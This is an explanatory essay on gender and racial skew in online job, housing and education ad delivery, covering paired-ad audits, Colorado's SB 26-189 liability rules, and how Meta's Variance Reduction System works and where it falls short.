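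The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* divides liability for discrimination involving an automated decision between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. Polis's draft, as Bloomberg Government described it, had a simpler rule that made the developer liable if the deployer used the tool as designed and the deployer liable otherwise. The final version is better suited to cases where both did something wrong.

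The law doesn't create joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. Since the 1980s, Colorado has generally made defendants in injury cases pay only their own shares, though it's less clear how that rule applies to discrimination. If it does, victims bear the risk that one company can't pay.

Colorado also voids indemnity clauses that would undo this division by making someone else pay for a developer's or deployer's own discrimination. Companies can still buy insurance, and a developer that met its disclosure duties can still rely on an indemnity if the customer used the tool in a way the developer never intended.

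EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the law exempts many industries and that individuals can't sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, although people can still bring discrimination claims under older statutes. By contrast, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses get at least twelve months to comply after the state publishes its final rules. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

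The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In May 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* that xAI's lawsuit might delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date in *A view from DC* on 20 November 2026.

Colorado's new law will not cover the warehouse ad in any case. The law applies to "consequential decisions" about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters, but the legislature excluded advertising from that definition. An ad system that the EU treats as high-risk is therefore exempt in Colorado. If a woman applies for the warehouse job and a ranking tool unlawfully screens her out, the employer and the tool's developer may have to share the liability. If she never sees the ad, she can rely only on the older anti-discrimination statutes.

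## Whether the optimizer or the instruction causes the skew

How responsibility is divided between an employer and a platform depends partly on how much each shaped the audience. Their shares were easy to calculate for the warehouse ad because its bids and predictions were invented. Nobody outside Meta can see its real bids and predictions, so researchers have had to look for causes by buying ads and changing one thing at a time.

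Earlier experiments, such as the 2015 study of Google's ads by Datta and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, couldn't separate the possible causes of a skew. The researchers used a tool called AdFisher to simulate male and female users and record the ads Google showed them. *Questioning the Fairness of Targeting Ads Online* (Spice, 2015) reports that significantly fewer women than men saw ads offering help in getting jobs that paid more than $200,000. Because the researchers hadn't placed those ads, they couldn't tell whether the advertiser had asked for men, rivals had outbid it for women, or Google's software had shown them to men more often.

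### How a paired-ad audit works

In a paired-ad audit, researchers act as the advertiser. They run two ads that differ in only one respect, with the same target audience, timing, budget and objective, and compare who sees them. Ali and colleagues first used the method in 2019. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) describes it as the only known way for outsiders to isolate the effect of the platform's software.

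Nothing the two ads share can explain why one reaches more men. If both have the same target audience, the difference doesn't come from targeting. If they run at the same time, it doesn't come from a football match that keeps men offline for the afternoon. Competition from advertisers who want female customers can't explain it either, because it raises the price of reaching women for both ads. That leaves how the platform treated whatever differed between the ads.

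Auditors compare the audiences of two ads instead of judging either audience alone. When Ali and colleagues advertised housing to equal numbers of Black and White voters, some of the ads reached audiences that were over 72% Black, while others reached audiences that were only 51% Black. A control ad that linked to Google and had nothing to do with housing reached an audience similar to the first group's, so the ads with 51% Black audiences were the unusual ones.

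Auditors then check whether the gap could be due to chance. If a share s₁ of the first ad's audience is female and a share s₂ of the second's, the test is

**Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two audiences and p is the share of women in both combined. A Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance about one time in twenty if the platform treated the ads alike.

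*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* describes a test using LinkedIn ads for driving jobs at Instacart, a grocery delivery service, and at Domino's. In one run, the Instacart ad reached 232 women and 194 men whose sex the researchers could infer, and the Domino's ad reached 233 women and 241 men. The audiences were 54.5% and 49.2% female, a gap of 5.3 percentage points. The Z-score was about 1.6, so the researchers counted this run as showing no skew. With audiences this small, they could only have detected a gap of about 6.5 points or more.

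### Inferring race from location

Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, but it does report their location. Ali and colleagues combined that with public voter records from North Carolina, in which people state their own race. They uploaded a list with only White voters from around Raleigh and Wilmington and only Black voters from around Charlotte, Greensboro and Greenville. When Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, they counted that person as White. LinkedIn doesn't report gender to advertisers, so the 2021 study used the same method, with men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half.

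The method leaves out some of the people who saw the ads. About 10% of Ali and colleagues' deliveries fell outside the chosen areas, perhaps because voters had moved or were travelling. *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues, 2022) lost under 1%, because it used two whole states, Florida and North Carolina. The loss was much larger on LinkedIn, which hides a county's figures when two or fewer people there saw the ad. This removed between 31% and 44% of the audience in the runs for which the researchers gave a breakdown. They assumed that the missing people resembled the rest, which is plausible but can't be checked from outside.

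A few people will also be miscounted. A White voter from Raleigh who sees the ad on a trip to Charlotte counts as Black. If a share e of each group is in the other group's area, the gap that auditors measure is

**measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap**

so if 5% of people were in the wrong place, a true gap of 20 points would look like 18. Errors of this kind make skew look smaller than it is.

Regional differences are a more serious problem, because they can look like racial ones. If people in Charlotte are more interested in luxury flats, and everyone counted there is Black, the ad will seem to favour Black users. Researchers can correct for this by running each ad twice, swapping which race comes from which area. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) reports one such test, in which the same college ad reached an audience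 that was about 52% Black the first time and 70% Black after the swap. Ali and colleagues swapped the areas for their housing ads but not for their job ads, so their figures on race in job ads are less reliable than their figures on gender, which came directly from Facebook.

In a later study, Imana and colleagues uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and White voters, but the people Facebook matched to accounts were about 43% Black and 57% White. Although this imbalance affects both ads in a pair equally, it is another reason not to treat 50% as the expected result for a single ad.

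Few US states publish voters' race, so auditors who want to work elsewhere may have to guess it from names and addresses, which introduces much more error. Imana and colleagues tested a standard guessing method on North Carolina voters and found that, at the confidence threshold Meta also uses, about 47% of the people it labelled Black were White. They proved that if the platform's skew follows people's true race, such errors can hide skew in a paired audit but can't create it. I calculate that, with their error rates and ignoring chance variation, a true gap of ten points would shrink to about three.

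### What happens when only the ad changes

Ali and colleagues first tested ads with no legal significance, promoting a bodybuilding site and a cosmetics site to the same kind of audience, with the same budget and no gender targeting. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% male and the cosmetics ad's over 90% female. Most of the difference came from the pictures. With a blank image and no text, the two ads reached audiences that were 48% and 40% male, and adding a headline and text changed little.

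These gaps were there from the start of each campaign, before many people could have responded, which suggests that Facebook did not learn them from men clicking on one ad and women on the other. The researchers also swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours. Within an hour the audiences had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed noticeably.

Another test removed differences in how viewers reacted to the pictures. The researchers took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made them 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but a computer could still read the image data. All the ads had the same text and link. When the target audience was every adult in the United States, the audience was about 60% men for the "male" pictures and about 45% men for the "female" pictures, almost the same as when the pictures were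 visible. The squares looked identical to viewers, so their reactions can't have caused the difference. Facebook's software must have used the image data, although the researchers couldn't tell exactly how.

They then advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each, to one audience in North Carolina. The objective was clicks.

| Job advertised | Audience, all five pictures combined |
|---|---|
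| Lumber worker | Over 90% men, over 70% White |
| Supermarket cashier | About 85% women |
| Janitor | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |
| Taxi driver | About 75% Black |

Most of the differences between jobs remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for 55 comparisons. The housing ads showed little skew by gender but some by race. Their audiences ranged from about 27% White for luxury rentals to 49% White for cheap houses for sale.

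The research group AlgorithmWatch replicated the Facebook findings with European users in 2020. In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness ran four job ads in the United Kingdom, open to all adults. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the ad for pilots, while women made up 95% for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists. These differences show that an ad's content affects who sees it, but the platform could still argue that more men than women may be qualified mechanics.

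### Jobs with the same qualifications

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed their 2021 audit to answer that defence. They paired jobs that needed similar qualifications but were at companies, or in industries, with different proportions of women. For example, anyone qualified to deliver pizza for Domino's can probably deliver groceries for Instacart. The ads used company logos or pictures of offices, not people, and each had a budget of $50. The researchers ran every pair three times on each platform in February 2021, with different groups of North Carolina voters.

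In their first runs, they set the ad objective to conversions, meaning actions such as applying for the job. They later repeated the Facebook runs with the objective set to reach, meaning showing the ad to as many people as possible. The last three columns show how many runs had a statistically significant gap.

| Pair of employers | Women in the existing workforce | Facebook, conversions | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversions |
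|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's and Instacart (drivers) | 2% and over 50% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Nvidia and Netflix (software engineers) | 19% of all staff and 35% of technical staff | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Leith Automotive and Reeds Jewelers (sales) | 17.9% and 62% in their industries | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the ad for the employer with more women reached relatively more women. LinkedIn's only significant result was marginal, and the paper is inconsistent about which employer's ad reached more women. LinkedIn's audiences were also small, so its software may produce modest skews that this test missed. But for the sales jobs, Facebook's Z scores were 11 or more, while LinkedIn's ranged from 1.5 to 2.2. That is good evidence that a large platform can deliver job ads with much less skew than Facebook did in 2021.

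Equal qualifications don't guarantee equal interest. Women might prefer Instacart's hours, or might have heard from friends who work there. If so, Facebook's software could have been predicting real differences in who would apply. The audit rules out qualifications as a justification, but it can't show whether the predictions were wrong.

### Colleges with similar entry requirements

Imana and colleagues applied the same idea to race, pairing ads for for-profit colleges with ads for public universities. In 2022, Black students made up 25% of students at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers chose colleges that admitted about half or more of their applicants and offered online degrees, so that neither grades nor distance should matter much. They ran the ads on Meta between April 2023 and April 2024, with visits to the colleges' websites as the goal.

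With neutral pictures of campuses or logos, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six runs, and the gap was statistically significant in five. The gaps were smaller than those in the most skewed job ads. In one run that paired Strayer University with Colorado State, the gap was 7 points. It was 11 points in a comparable run that used pictures like those in the colleges' own ads, with a Black student for Strayer and a White one for Colorado State.

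They also tested three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The ad for one of them, DeVry, reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's ad. The gap was significant for two of the three. Here the harm may come from seeing the ad rather than missing it, since students at for-profit colleges tend to have higher loan defaults and lower earnings than comparable students elsewhere.

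The researchers conclude that Meta's software discriminates by race. Their data show that it treats the two kinds of college differently, but the reason is less certain because colleges also differ in reputation and in who knows their graduates, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't control for everything. Whatever the cause, a college that wanted to recruit evenly would still face the skew.

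These results are also more current than those for jobs. The Facebook job-ad audits predate October 2023, when Meta extended its correction system to job ads, but that system doesn't cover education ads.

### The people in the picture

In April 2022, Kaplan and colleagues advertised a career guide with 100 stock photographs, balanced by race, sex and age, changing only the person shown. They ran each photograph twice, swapping the states from which they drew Black and White voters between runs. The audience was 73.8% Black when the picture showed a Black person and 56.3% when it showed a White person. Pictures of children reached more women, and pictures of older people reached older users.

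Stock photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and expression. To remove those differences, the researchers generated faces with a neural network and altered one characteristic at a time, so that the same imaginary person could appear as Black or White, young or old. The skew remained, with pictures of Black adults reaching an audience that was 81% Black on average, compared with 50% for pictures of White adults.

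The effect was weaker in job ads but still significant. In one example, two ads for the same job reached audiences that were 56% and 29% White, depending on the face shown.

The employer and the platform both contribute to the skew. The employer chooses the face in the ad, and Nagaraj Rao and Korolova found that many employers show only one sex. The platform determines how that choice affects who sees the ad. An employer who pictures a Black worker to make Black applicants feel welcome may not expect Facebook to show the ad to fewer White people.

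### What happens when only the instruction changes

Researchers can also keep the ad the same and vary the advertiser's instructions. Ali and colleagues ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest. This fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation that women cost more to reach. Only the budget changed, so even a neutral instruction can affect who sees the ad.

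The campaign's objective also matters to who sees the ads. The state agency that Corpus and Koenecke worked with ran two Google Search campaigns for 31 weeks in 2024. Their settings were the same except that one was set to maximize clicks and the other to maximize conversions, defined as further clicks on useful links within the agency's website. Among viewers whose gender Google had inferred, 55.0% were men in the clicks campaign and 48.6% in the conversions campaign.

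One possible reason is that men were more likely to click on the ad, while women were slightly more likely to go on to use the site. An agency that asked for clicks was therefore, probably without realising it, asking for something men did more often. Corpus and Koenecke couldn't confirm this, because they couldn't see Google's auctions and didn't run a paired-ad audit. But their figures suggest that an advertiser can reduce a skew by asking for the result it wants. For an employer, that result is suitable applicants, and clicks may be a poor substitute for them.

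### Skew in a campaign that asks only for reach

The 2021 researchers used their reach campaigns to argue that the platform is responsible for any discrimination that the employer's request can't explain. If an employer asks for conversions, the platform can say that it merely looked for the people most likely to provide them. An employer who asks for reach wants as many people as possible to see the ad, whether they are men or women. If the paired ads still reach different audiences, a request for clicks or applications can't be the reason.

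Auction prices can explain why the audiences for the Domino's and Instacart ads are both mostly male, but not why one is more male than the other. A reach campaign still goes through an auction, so it will tend to reach men if women cost more to reach, but this should affect both ads alike.

Something in the platform's scoring must therefore distinguish between the ads, and it may be the quality score. Ali and colleagues quote a Facebook description from the time, in which this part of the formula included how interesting or useful a given user would find the ad. A small difference in that score could be enough to skew the audience. Suppose neither employer asks for clicks, both bid 10 cents per view, and the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth any amount between 8 and 16 cents. The platform adds 2 cents to the Domino's ad for men and 1 cent for women, and does the reverse for Instacart.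 The Domino's ad then wins 50% of its auctions for men and 37.5% for women, so its audience is 57% male, while Instacart's is 43% male.

Rivals' prices could also produce a gap in a subtler way. Suppose the platform values the Instacart ad at 14 cents and the Domino's ad at 12, for men and women alike. If rivals bid 8 to 16 cents for men and 10 to 18 for women, the Instacart audience will be 60% male and the Domino's audience 67% male. The platform has made no distinction between the sexes, but the lower-valued ad loses more of the expensive auctions. A paired-ad audit doesn't completely rule this out.

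Differences in the strength of the ads are unlikely to be the main explanation. The employer with fewer women would need to have had the weaker ad in all three pairs, which would happen by chance only one time in eight. The transparent pictures are stronger evidence. Those ads were also set to maximize reach, and the results followed gender stereotypes even though viewers saw only white squares.

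The argument therefore shows that Facebook's software contributed to the skew independently of any request for clicks, but not that it caused all of the skew in an ordinary campaign. The gaps were smaller when the researchers asked for reach, which suggests that asking for conversions widened them, though the comparison is imperfect because the conversion and reach campaigns ran at different times. Most employers probably want applications, as the researchers assumed when they chose conversions for their main test.

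The employer and the platform both cause the extra skew that comes with conversions, because the employer made the request and the platform decided how to carry it out. The researchers argue that the platform may still be responsible, because it controls how the optimizer works and knows from the employer's declaration that this is a job ad. It could limit the skew or stop offering that objective for jobs. That is a reasonable argument about what the platform should do, but it depends on the platform's power and knowledge, not on the reach experiment. An employer who knows that reach produces less skew and asks for clicks anyway also bears some responsibility.

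### What outsiders cannot measure

The audits show that Facebook's software responds to an ad's content, but they don't show how it reaches its decisions. It may have learned from past clicks on similar ads, from the employer's existing followers or from the picture. Without access to the software's predictions, researchers can't tell whether it underestimated women's interest or estimated it accurately, so they can't tell whether correcting the skew would reduce the employer's clicks.

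The audits also don't show how common skew is. Researchers chose lumber workers, nurses and pizza drivers because they expected to find skew there. Ali and colleagues say their results may not hold for every lumber ad, let alone every job ad. An estimate for the whole platform would need a random sample of real campaigns, with the audience of each, and only the platform has that data. Outside researchers have to buy their own ads. The 2021 audit took several months and nearly $5,000 in ads, and covered three kinds of job.

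The number of people who lost a job or a home is even harder to estimate, because the auditors counted people who saw ads, not people who were hired. In the warehouse example, an even split would have given women 250 more views. At a click rate of 0.8%, that is two more clicks. If one click in twenty led to a job, women lost a tenth of a job per thousand views, probably to men. The losses could be large over many campaigns, but these click and hiring rates are invented, and no audit has measured the real ones.

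## Who can detect the skew and correct it

Researchers who buy test ads can show that a platform skews its audiences, but they can't change how it delivers ads. Meta has tried two remedies under legal settlements. In 2019 it agreed to remove some of the information that advertisers and one of its own tools could use to discriminate. In 2022 it agreed to measure who was seeing housing ads and to adjust the bidding when the audience was skewed. The second remedy addressed the skew more directly but made ads more expensive.

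### Deleting the inputs

In March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Facebook withdrew targeting options for housing ads if their names directly described people in a protected group or seemed to be associated with one. Fortune (2019) reported that Facebook would also require advertisers of homes, jobs and credit to certify that they complied with anti-discrimination laws, and would vet their ads with staff and software.

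Facebook also changed its lookalike tool, which found users who resembled the people on an advertiser's list, such as the company's current staff. It agreed that the tool would no longer consider protected traits when building audiences for these ads, and renamed the modified version Special Ad Audience.

Sapiezynski and colleagues audited both versions in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022). Imana and colleagues summarise the audit as finding that demographic bias persisted despite the changes.

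For example, suppose the warehouse employer uploads a list of its staff, many of whom follow pages about forklifts. The tool ignores sex and looks for other people who follow those pages. If 30% of the city's men and 10% of its women follow them, and the city has equal numbers of men and women, the new audience will be 75% male.

Deleting an input therefore prevents a skew only if the remaining data don't contain much the same information. It can also make a skew harder to find, because counting the women who saw an ad requires knowing which viewers were women. A platform that wants an even audience has to check who saw the ad, which requires data on the traits it is trying not to discriminate by.

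### How the Variance Reduction System works

The 2022 settlement took that approach for housing ads. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum available at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta earned about that much from advertising every half minute in 2021. The settlement mainly required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta later chose to apply VRS to job and credit ads too.

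VRS starts with a baseline. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw. For women, the calculation is:

**Eligible ratio = ads shown to eligible women in 30 days ÷ ads shown to all eligible people in 30 days**

If a city has equal numbers of men and women on Facebook but women see 60 ads for every 40 that men see, the eligible ratio for women is 60%. Counting ads seen is reasonable because Meta can show ads only to people who open its apps. It also means that people who rarely open them have little effect on the ratio, and people who haven't opened them for a month have none.

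Once the ad is running, VRS calculates who has actually seen it:

**Delivery ratio = times women saw this ad ÷ times anyone saw it**

It then compares the two ratios for each group:

**Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

For sex, the groups are men and women, and Meta leaves out users whose sex it doesn't know. For race, they are Black, Hispanic, White and everyone else. "Variance" here means roughly the smallest share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the audience to match the baseline, which differs from its usual statistical meaning. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced view counts twice, once in the group that got too many and once in the group that got too few.

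Meta relies on users to state their own sex and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes. It uses these data only as totals, with random noise added to protect privacy.

When the variance is too high, VRS multiplies the bid to raise or lower it. A learned model predicts which change is more likely to reduce the variance, using the latest measurement and a compressed description of the person about to see an ad. The description leaves out the person's sex and race. The same patterns in online behaviour that can produce a skew let VRS correct it without knowing an individual's sex. Imana and colleagues note that advertisers never learn the multiplier or what it cost them.

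### Correcting the warehouse ad

In the original auction example, men and women each provided 1,000 chances to show the ad, so the eligible ratio is 50% for both. The audience was 75% male:

**Variance = ½ × (|0.50 − 0.75| + |0.50 − 0.25|) = 0.25**

A quarter of the views would have to move from men to women. VRS could do this by raising the bid for women from $10 to $15. The ad would then be worth 15 × 0.008 + 0.02 = 0.14 for a woman, the same as for a man. It would win three quarters of its auctions for each group, so men and women would each see it 750 times and the variance would be zero.

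This would cost more. If the employer pays its full bid for every click, the nine clicks from men still cost $90, and the six from women also cost $90. That is $180 for 1,500 views, or 12 cents a view, up from 11 cents. An employer with only $110 to spend would get about 917 views instead of 1,000. Views by women would rise from 250 to 458, while those by men would fall from 750 to 458.

The employer bears this cost if Meta charges it the higher bid. Meta could instead count the extra $5 in the auction but bill the employer only $10 per click, and bear the cost itself.

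VRS could also reach zero variance by cutting the bid for men by a third. The ad would then be worth 0.10 for everyone, and men and women would each see it 250 times. Women would see the ad no more often than before, so nobody would gain from that correction in these auctions.

### Targets and compliance

The settlement would have lapsed at the end of 2022 if Meta and the Justice Department hadn't agreed on how well VRS had to work. They reached agreement in January 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's letter to the judge, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023). The targets are for "coverage", the percentage of housing ads whose variance is no more than 10%, or no more than 5%. They rose in three stages during 2023.

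The letter says the vast majority of housing ads have more than 1,000 views. For these ads, the targets and results at the 10% level were as follows.

| Reporting period ending | Sex: target | Sex: result | Race: target | Race: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 82.6% | 89.7% | 72.2% | 77.2% |
| December 2023 | 91.7% | 94.8% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| August 2024 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |

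The April figures come from the first compliance report, which the Justice Department published. The others come from two Guidehouse reports, from March and October 2024, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*. Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent, to check Meta's compliance.

A variance of 10% still allows a noticeable skew, such as a 60% male audience when the baseline is equal. To bring the warehouse ad within this standard, VRS would need to raise the bid for women to only $12.50. The targets also set no limit on how skewed the remaining ads can be, so one housing ad in twelve could have an almost entirely male audience.

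Guidehouse recalculated the coverage and got exactly the same results as Meta. This suggests Meta's arithmetic was correct, but Guidehouse used totals Meta supplied and ran no test ads of its own, so it had little chance of finding an error in those totals. Under the settlement, Guidehouse could ask for any further information it considered necessary, and the court could settle disputes over these requests.

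One problem Guidehouse found was in the samples Meta's software uses to estimate the eligible audience. The software normally requests 6,000 users, but in late 2023 about one sample in ten contained fewer than three quarters of the number requested. Guidehouse concluded that the problem was too small to affect compliance, although Meta had passed one of the race targets for that period by only 1.2 percentage points.

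The race figures warrant more caution than the sex figures because errors in estimating race tend to hide a skew. The true variance by race may therefore have been higher than Meta reported.

### An outside test of VRS

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's data by running the same ad twice, once with VRS and once without. They turned VRS on by declaring the ad as a housing ad. Leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service.

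They made 36 comparisons, 18 for race and 18 for sex. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 views. The two copies went to separate but similar groups of North Carolina voters so that the copies wouldn't bid against each other.

Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without VRS and below 10% in all of them with it, including 15 below 5%. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without VRS, so the results for sex are much weaker evidence of how well VRS works.

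The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with VRS. This is slightly circular, because those ads were bound to look close to their own average. But the estimate, 42% Black and 58% White, nearly matched the mix of voters whom Meta had linked to accounts. The improvement is probably real, and the researchers' findings are better evidence on this point than Guidehouse's reports, because the researchers knew the voters' self-reported race.

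Ads corrected with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same money, and the cost per person reached rose by an average of 12.02%. An employer that would otherwise spend $1,000 to reach a given number of people would need to spend about $120 more.

A smaller experiment in the same study matters more for a job ad like the warehouse one. The researchers ran the hair-product ad on three audiences and changed only how they declared the ad.

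| Declared as | Black share of views |
|---|---|
| No special category (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |

Variance for the ads declared as employment or credit stayed above 10%, the limit that housing ads had to meet. Meta never had a legal duty to meet that limit for job ads, and it may have configured VRS more loosely for them. But this finding comes from one ad, run three times, for a product unrelated to jobs. It also concerns only race, and VRS might work better for sex. The experiment is a good reason to ask Meta what target it uses for job ads, but it doesn't show how well VRS works for them in general.

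### Three gaps in the settlement

Imana and colleagues also found that Meta could comply with the settlement without giving many more people access to opportunities.

The settlement's variance measure counts views rather than people. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero. The researchers recommend basing the measure on reach instead.

Every ad above the minimum size also counts equally towards the targets, whether it has a thousand views or a million. Meta could therefore leave the largest campaigns uncorrected and still comply. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers used nearly 33,000 US political ads with 1.3 billion total views, assuming that housing ads vary in size in much the same way. The race target allows 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19%, about 79% of all views would go uncorrected. The researchers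 present this as a possibility and don't accuse Meta of doing it. Separate targets for small and large campaigns would prevent it.

The third gap is that Meta can level down, or even out an audience by showing the ad less to the group that was seeing more of it. The settlement doesn't require total views to stay the same. In four of the six comparisons using the hair-product ad, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. This was worse than the trade-off in the warehouse example, where a fixed budget at least bought more views from women.

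*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer Ebadolahi (2025) wrote for Upturn, turns these findings into minimum standards for a fair delivery system. It is based on the same study, so it isn't independent evidence, but it also identifies gaps in VRS. For example, VRS doesn't cover education or health care ads, or correct for disability or national origin.

VRS also doesn't correct for combinations of traits. Suppose the eligible audience contains equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, but only 500 Black men and 500 White women see the ad. Half the viewers are women and half are Black, so VRS would calculate zero variance for both sex and race, even though no Black women saw the ad.

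### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method. They ran four $5 campaigns aimed separately at Black men, Black women, White men and White women, instead of one $20 campaign with VRS. They compared the two approaches 36 times.

In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group than VRS did, so it also cost less per person. This suggests that much of the extra cost of VRS comes from how Meta built it and isn't necessary for fairness.

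The study doesn't establish why splitting was cheaper, but the warehouse example suggests a possible reason. VRS pays more to win a larger share of the auctions for women. A separate campaign for women can keep the original bid and wait for more of the cheap auctions. The table compares ways to spend $110 if the employer pays its full bid per click.

| Method | Views by men | Views by women | Cost per view |
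|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign, no correction | 750 | 250 | 11.0 cents |
| Bid for women raised to $15 | 458 | 458 | 12.0 cents |
| $55 for each group, $10 bids | 458 | 688 | 9.6 cents |
| $66 for men, $44 for women, $10 bids | 550 | 550 | 10.0 cents |

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal views. In the third row, women see the ad more often than men because views by women cost less at this bid. In the fourth row, spending a smaller share of the budget on women corrects this.

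However, splitting the budget requires more chances to show the ad. The original campaign took part in 1,000 auctions for women. The campaign in the fourth row needs 2,200, because the ad still wins only a quarter of them. An employer that can run its ad for longer might not mind, but one that has to fill a vacancy by Friday might be better off paying more per view.

The warehouse employer couldn't split its budget this way, because Meta doesn't let it target job ads by sex. The researchers could because they had voter lists and weren't advertising jobs. They suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers, using the same estimates it makes for VRS. Meta already has tools that automatically divide a campaign's budget to improve performance, so this doesn't seem much to ask.

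### After 27 June 2026

When the parties agreed on the targets for VRS, an official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* said federal monitoring should send "a strong signal to other tech companies". Court oversight of VRS was due to end on 27 June 2026. As of early December 2026, neither Meta nor the department appears to have said publicly whether VRS is still running for housing or job ads.

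The official record is sparse even for the period before the deadline. The department's case summary lists five compliance reports, the last from October 2024, and the department last updated that page in January 2025. Meta was supposed to keep reporting every four months until the settlement ended.

The *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, shows that as of 9 July 2026 Meta still required US advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads. This is only weak evidence that VRS is still running, because Meta also uses those declarations to restrict targeting and would probably need them even if it had turned VRS off.

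Meta has reasons to keep VRS, since it has already built the system and dropping it could bring bad publicity and new lawsuits. It also has reasons to drop it, since VRS makes ads less effective for the money and the court's power to enforce the settlement ended when the settlement expired. The expiry also ended the government's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations.

Outsiders could check whether Meta has turned off or weakened VRS. The method that Imana and colleagues used should still work if Meta accepts the same declarations, and at $20 per ad their 36 main comparisons cost no more than $1,440. If an ad declared as housing now has the same skewed audience as an undeclared one, Meta has probably done so.

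### What an advertiser can do alone

An advertiser has more options if its ad isn't for housing, a job or credit. Corpus and Koenecke, who helped a US state agency with its Google ads for small-business support, could use gender targeting to correct the skew towards men. The simplest approach would have been to split the campaign into two, one for each sex, and set their budgets to reach as many women as men.

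But Google labels some users' sex "unknown" because they are logged out or leave too little information online. Advertisers can target users labelled male or female but have no direct way to target unknown users, so separate campaigns for men and women would exclude them. That might create a new unfairness. Corpus and Koenecke point out that people with little online history are more likely to be poor, and that some unknown users are non-binary.

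Missing data also make it harder to tell whether an audience is balanced. Suppose an ad gets 450 views from users labelled male, 350 from users labelled female and 200 from unknown users. The advertiser keeps that campaign open to everyone, so it still reaches unknown users, and adds a second one for women, which brings another 100 views. The labelled audience is now balanced at 450 each. But women make up 41% of the 1,100 views if all the unknown users are men and 59% if they are all women, so the advertiser still cannot tell whether the whole audience is balanced.

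Corpus and Koenecke designed a split that included users of unknown gender along with those labelled male and female. The agency ran it in January and February 2025, and it reduced the skew. They describe it as a middle ground between more detailed targeting, which costs more, and no targeting, which leaves the skew in place. This was one agency's campaign on one platform, but unlike most tests of ad delivery, it involved a real advertiser trying to solve an actual problem.

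An agency like this has few ways to get better data. Platforms don't publish the accuracy of their labels, and Corpus and Koenecke cite research in which labels from data brokers were less accurate than a coin flip. They also note that an advertiser on Meta can volunteer for VRS by declaring its ad in a special category. But the advertiser would have to accept Meta's baseline, which may not be the one it wants. A government advertiser might care more about reaching Spanish speakers, for instance, or about matching the local population instead of the people who use Facebook most.

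Private employers can do much less, and switching platforms may not help. Corpus and Koenecke write that advertising platforms in general, not only Meta, don't let US advertisers target job, housing or credit ads by demographics.

Meta further reduced advertisers' control in August 2026 by removing the option to exclude placements, so an automated system now decides which apps show an ad, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (2026). This could affect who sees a job ad. In Lambrecht and Tucker's study, the audience for the STEM careers ad was 86% male on Instagram and 56% male on Facebook. An employer that notices such a difference can apparently no longer drop the more skewed app.

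Two months later, Meta began to let other advertisers use third-party advertising software to tailor parts of an ad to particular ages and genders, according to *Meta offers creative ad targeting for specific audiences* (Hutchinson, 2026). It is unclear whether this applies to job or housing ads. If it does, an employer could show women a picture of a woman driving a forklift, but it could also show them a less inviting one.

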